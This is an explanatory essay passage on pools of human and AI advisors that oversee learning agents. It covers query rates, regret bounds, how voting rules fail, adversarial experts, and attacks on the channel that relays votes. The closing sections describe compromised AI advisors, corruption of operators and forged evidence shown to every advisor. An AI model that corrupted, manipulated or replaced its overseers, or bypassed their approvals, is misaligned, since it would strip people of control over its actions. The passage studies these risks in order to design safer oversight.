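If the pessimistic agent asks less often, the pool has fewer chances to cause a catastrophe. Suppose the probability of asking on step *t* falls as 1/√t. This rate is only an illustration, because Cohen and Hutter don't prove a particular one. The agent then asks about 2,000 questions in a million steps. A pool that makes one fatal error in 10,000 answers would make 0.2 fatal errors on average, compared with 100 if the agent asked on every step. A majority vote of independent advisors, each with 80% accuracy, would need 45 advisors instead of 71 to keep the pool's share of the risk at 1% over the million steps.

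The total risk can keep growing even though the query rate approaches zero. Over 100 million steps, the same agent asks roughly 20,000 questions, and the expected number of fatal errors rises to two. A guarantee over an unlimited period requires either that the queries eventually stop or that the pool keep improving.

The guarantee of Plaut and colleagues does not benefit in the same way, because it compares the agent with a mentor who acts on every step, even when the agent does not ask. If the pool would make a fatal choice on one step in 10,000, its chance of surviving a million steps is practically zero. An agent can match that chance however few questions it asks.

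All these figures hold only if the advisors are as accurate on the agent's questions as they are in general. But the agent asks mainly about unfamiliar situations, which may be unfamiliar to the advisors too, so it should measure their accuracy on questions like the ones it will ask.

### Sensible members, senseless pool

A combined policy can be worse than every member's own policy. Suppose a robot has to wait out a fire in one of three equally safe rooms, connected by dangerous one-way passages from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A. Each of three mentors prefers a different room. In room A, the first mentor votes to stay, but the other two vote to move on because they want to reach B and C. The same happens in B and C, so a robot that follows the majority circles through the passages forever. Any one mentor would have settled it in a safe room within two moves.

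Asking the mentors to choose a whole plan instead of the next move would prevent this. A unanimity rule that keeps the robot where it is unless every mentor wants it to move would also work, provided the robot starts in one of the rooms. Low regret would not prevent the problem, because an agent that learns to circle like the pool has matched its mentor perfectly.

The combined policy can also be harder to learn. Suppose three mentors each approve one range of speeds for a machine. The first approves 0 to 100, the second 0 to 30 and the third 70 to 100. The majority approves 0 to 30 and 70 to 100 but rejects 50. An agent that expects a single range and has seen the majority approve 20 and 80 will conclude that 50 is safe.

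With seven mentors, a majority can approve up to four separate ranges of speeds. This raises the *VC dimension* from two to eight. The VC dimension is the largest number of cases that a class of policies can label yes or no in every possible combination, and the regret bound of Plaut and colleagues contains a term proportional to it. Requiring unanimity avoids this increase because the speeds that every mentor approves always form a single range or none at all.

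The agent can instead record every vote and learn to predict each member separately. It then applies the rule to the predicted votes to predict the pool's answer. It can be wrong about the pool only when it is wrong about at least one member, so it makes at most as many errors about the pool as it makes about the seven members combined. When there are more than two actions, Plaut and colleagues similarly run a separate copy of their algorithm for each action and add up the errors.

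These arguments extend theorems about one mentor, but the papers by Cohen and Hutter, Kosoy, and Plaut and colleagues contain no theorems about several. Plaut and colleagues knew of only two earlier papers that used outside help to limit regret in environments with irreversible mistakes and no resets. In Kosoy's paper, the help comes from a single advisor, and in the paper by Maillard and colleagues (2019), it consists of trial runs from the current situation.

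### Experiments with several trainers

Some learning agents already take advice from several trainers, but without such guarantees. According to *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Yamagata and colleagues (2021) had an agent estimate each trainer's consistency as it learned, so that it could use both reliable trainers and systematically wrong ones. The care robot of Love and colleagues does much the same.

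*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* tests how many reliable experts an agent needs. Simulated experts say which of two behaviours is better, each judging a different set of pairs. From their answers, the agent learns a reward function, which scores behaviours, and a positive or negative trust value for each expert. As with reliability estimates based on agreement, it is impossible to tell from the answers alone whether the agent has learned the right goal or its exact opposite.

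The agent learned the right direction in all 200 runs with three reliable experts and one adversarial one, but never with one reliable expert and three adversarial ones. Across all 66 possible mixtures of reliable, random and adversarial experts in a pool of ten, the agent succeeded about 99% of the time when reliable experts outnumbered adversarial ones, and about half the time when the numbers were equal. Random experts made little difference, so the reliable ones did not have to be a majority of the pool.

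The agent achieved this only if it started without strong opinions. When it began with a large random reward function, success with three reliable experts and one adversary fell to 36%, because it trusted whoever happened to agree with its first guess. It also handled consistent liars better than inconsistent ones, because it could reverse the answers of an expert who always lied but could only give less weight to one who sometimes lied. None of these adversaries waited to gain the agent's trust before lying.

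In *Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert*, Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues (2025) study an agent that wrongly assumes an expert is competent. The agent sees the results of the expert's choices but not the choices themselves. It looks for the hypothesis under which the best available action would produce these results. If an adversarial expert produces enough misleading results, the agent becomes "confidently wrong" and keeps losing at a constant rate, and more data from the expert only strengthens its mistake.

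The proposed remedy is to learn about the expert and the world at the same time. The agent keeps probabilities for what the expert tends to do, and learns from either the expert's results or its own, depending on which it expects to reveal more about the best action. This assumes that the expert's habits do not change and that the expert cannot fabricate results. The study covers only one expert. An agent with seven experts would have to track seven sets of habits and any relationships between them.

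### Pools of people and AI systems

People are slow and expensive advisors, so a falling query rate matters most when some of the mentors are human. If each answer takes five minutes, the 2,000 questions in the earlier example take each person about 167 hours, while answering at all one million steps would take about 83,000 hours. The questions are also unevenly spread, with a tenth of them coming in the first hundredth of the steps. Many agents may also face the same new situation at once, as Waymo's robotaxis did during the power cut.

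Tired people make more mistakes. If the accuracy of all seven advisors falls from 80% to 70%, the majority's error rate rises from 3.3% to 12.6%, even if their errors remain independent. Fatigue also undermines the assumption that each advisor follows a fixed policy, because someone may answer the same question differently at the end of a shift. AI models don't get tired, but several models may fail on the same question.

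Including people in the pool can limit these shared failures. Suppose the pool has four AI models and three people. If an action needs five approvals, at least one must come from a person, even if all the models are compromised. A stricter rule requires approval from at least three models and at least two people. Suppose each advisor is right 80% of the time, but the four models always make the same mistakes. The five-vote rule then approves 9.8% of bad actions and 79% of good ones, while the stricter rule approves 2.1% and 72%. If an attacker makes all the models approve everything, the five-vote rule approves 49% of bad actions and the stricter rule 10%.

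Under both rules, the agent has to wait for people to answer. If nobody answers in time, it gets no approval and takes its default action. An agent that may need to act within seconds could ask people in advance which emergency actions they would allow.

Neither rule helps if all the answers pass through one channel that an attacker controls. The essay *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* counts sabotaging the channel between a human operator and an AI system as advisor "corruption", along with manipulating or replacing the operator. Its guarantee requires an advisor that goes to extreme lengths to avoid corruption, acting as if the agent would behave in the worst possible way after any corruption. The essay concedes this assumption is unrealistically strong.

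Anyone who controls the channel between a pool of advisors and the system they advise can override all of their votes. If approval must be unanimous, seven independent advisors with 80% accuracy will approve a bad action once in 78,125 times. But if there is a 1% chance that someone has taken over the server that relays the votes, no voting threshold can bring the risk below about 1%. Digital signatures can stop the server from altering votes, but not from showing every advisor the same forged evidence. For grave decisions, some advisors should therefore get their evidence and send their answers by a separate route, such as inspecting the site and reporting by telephone.
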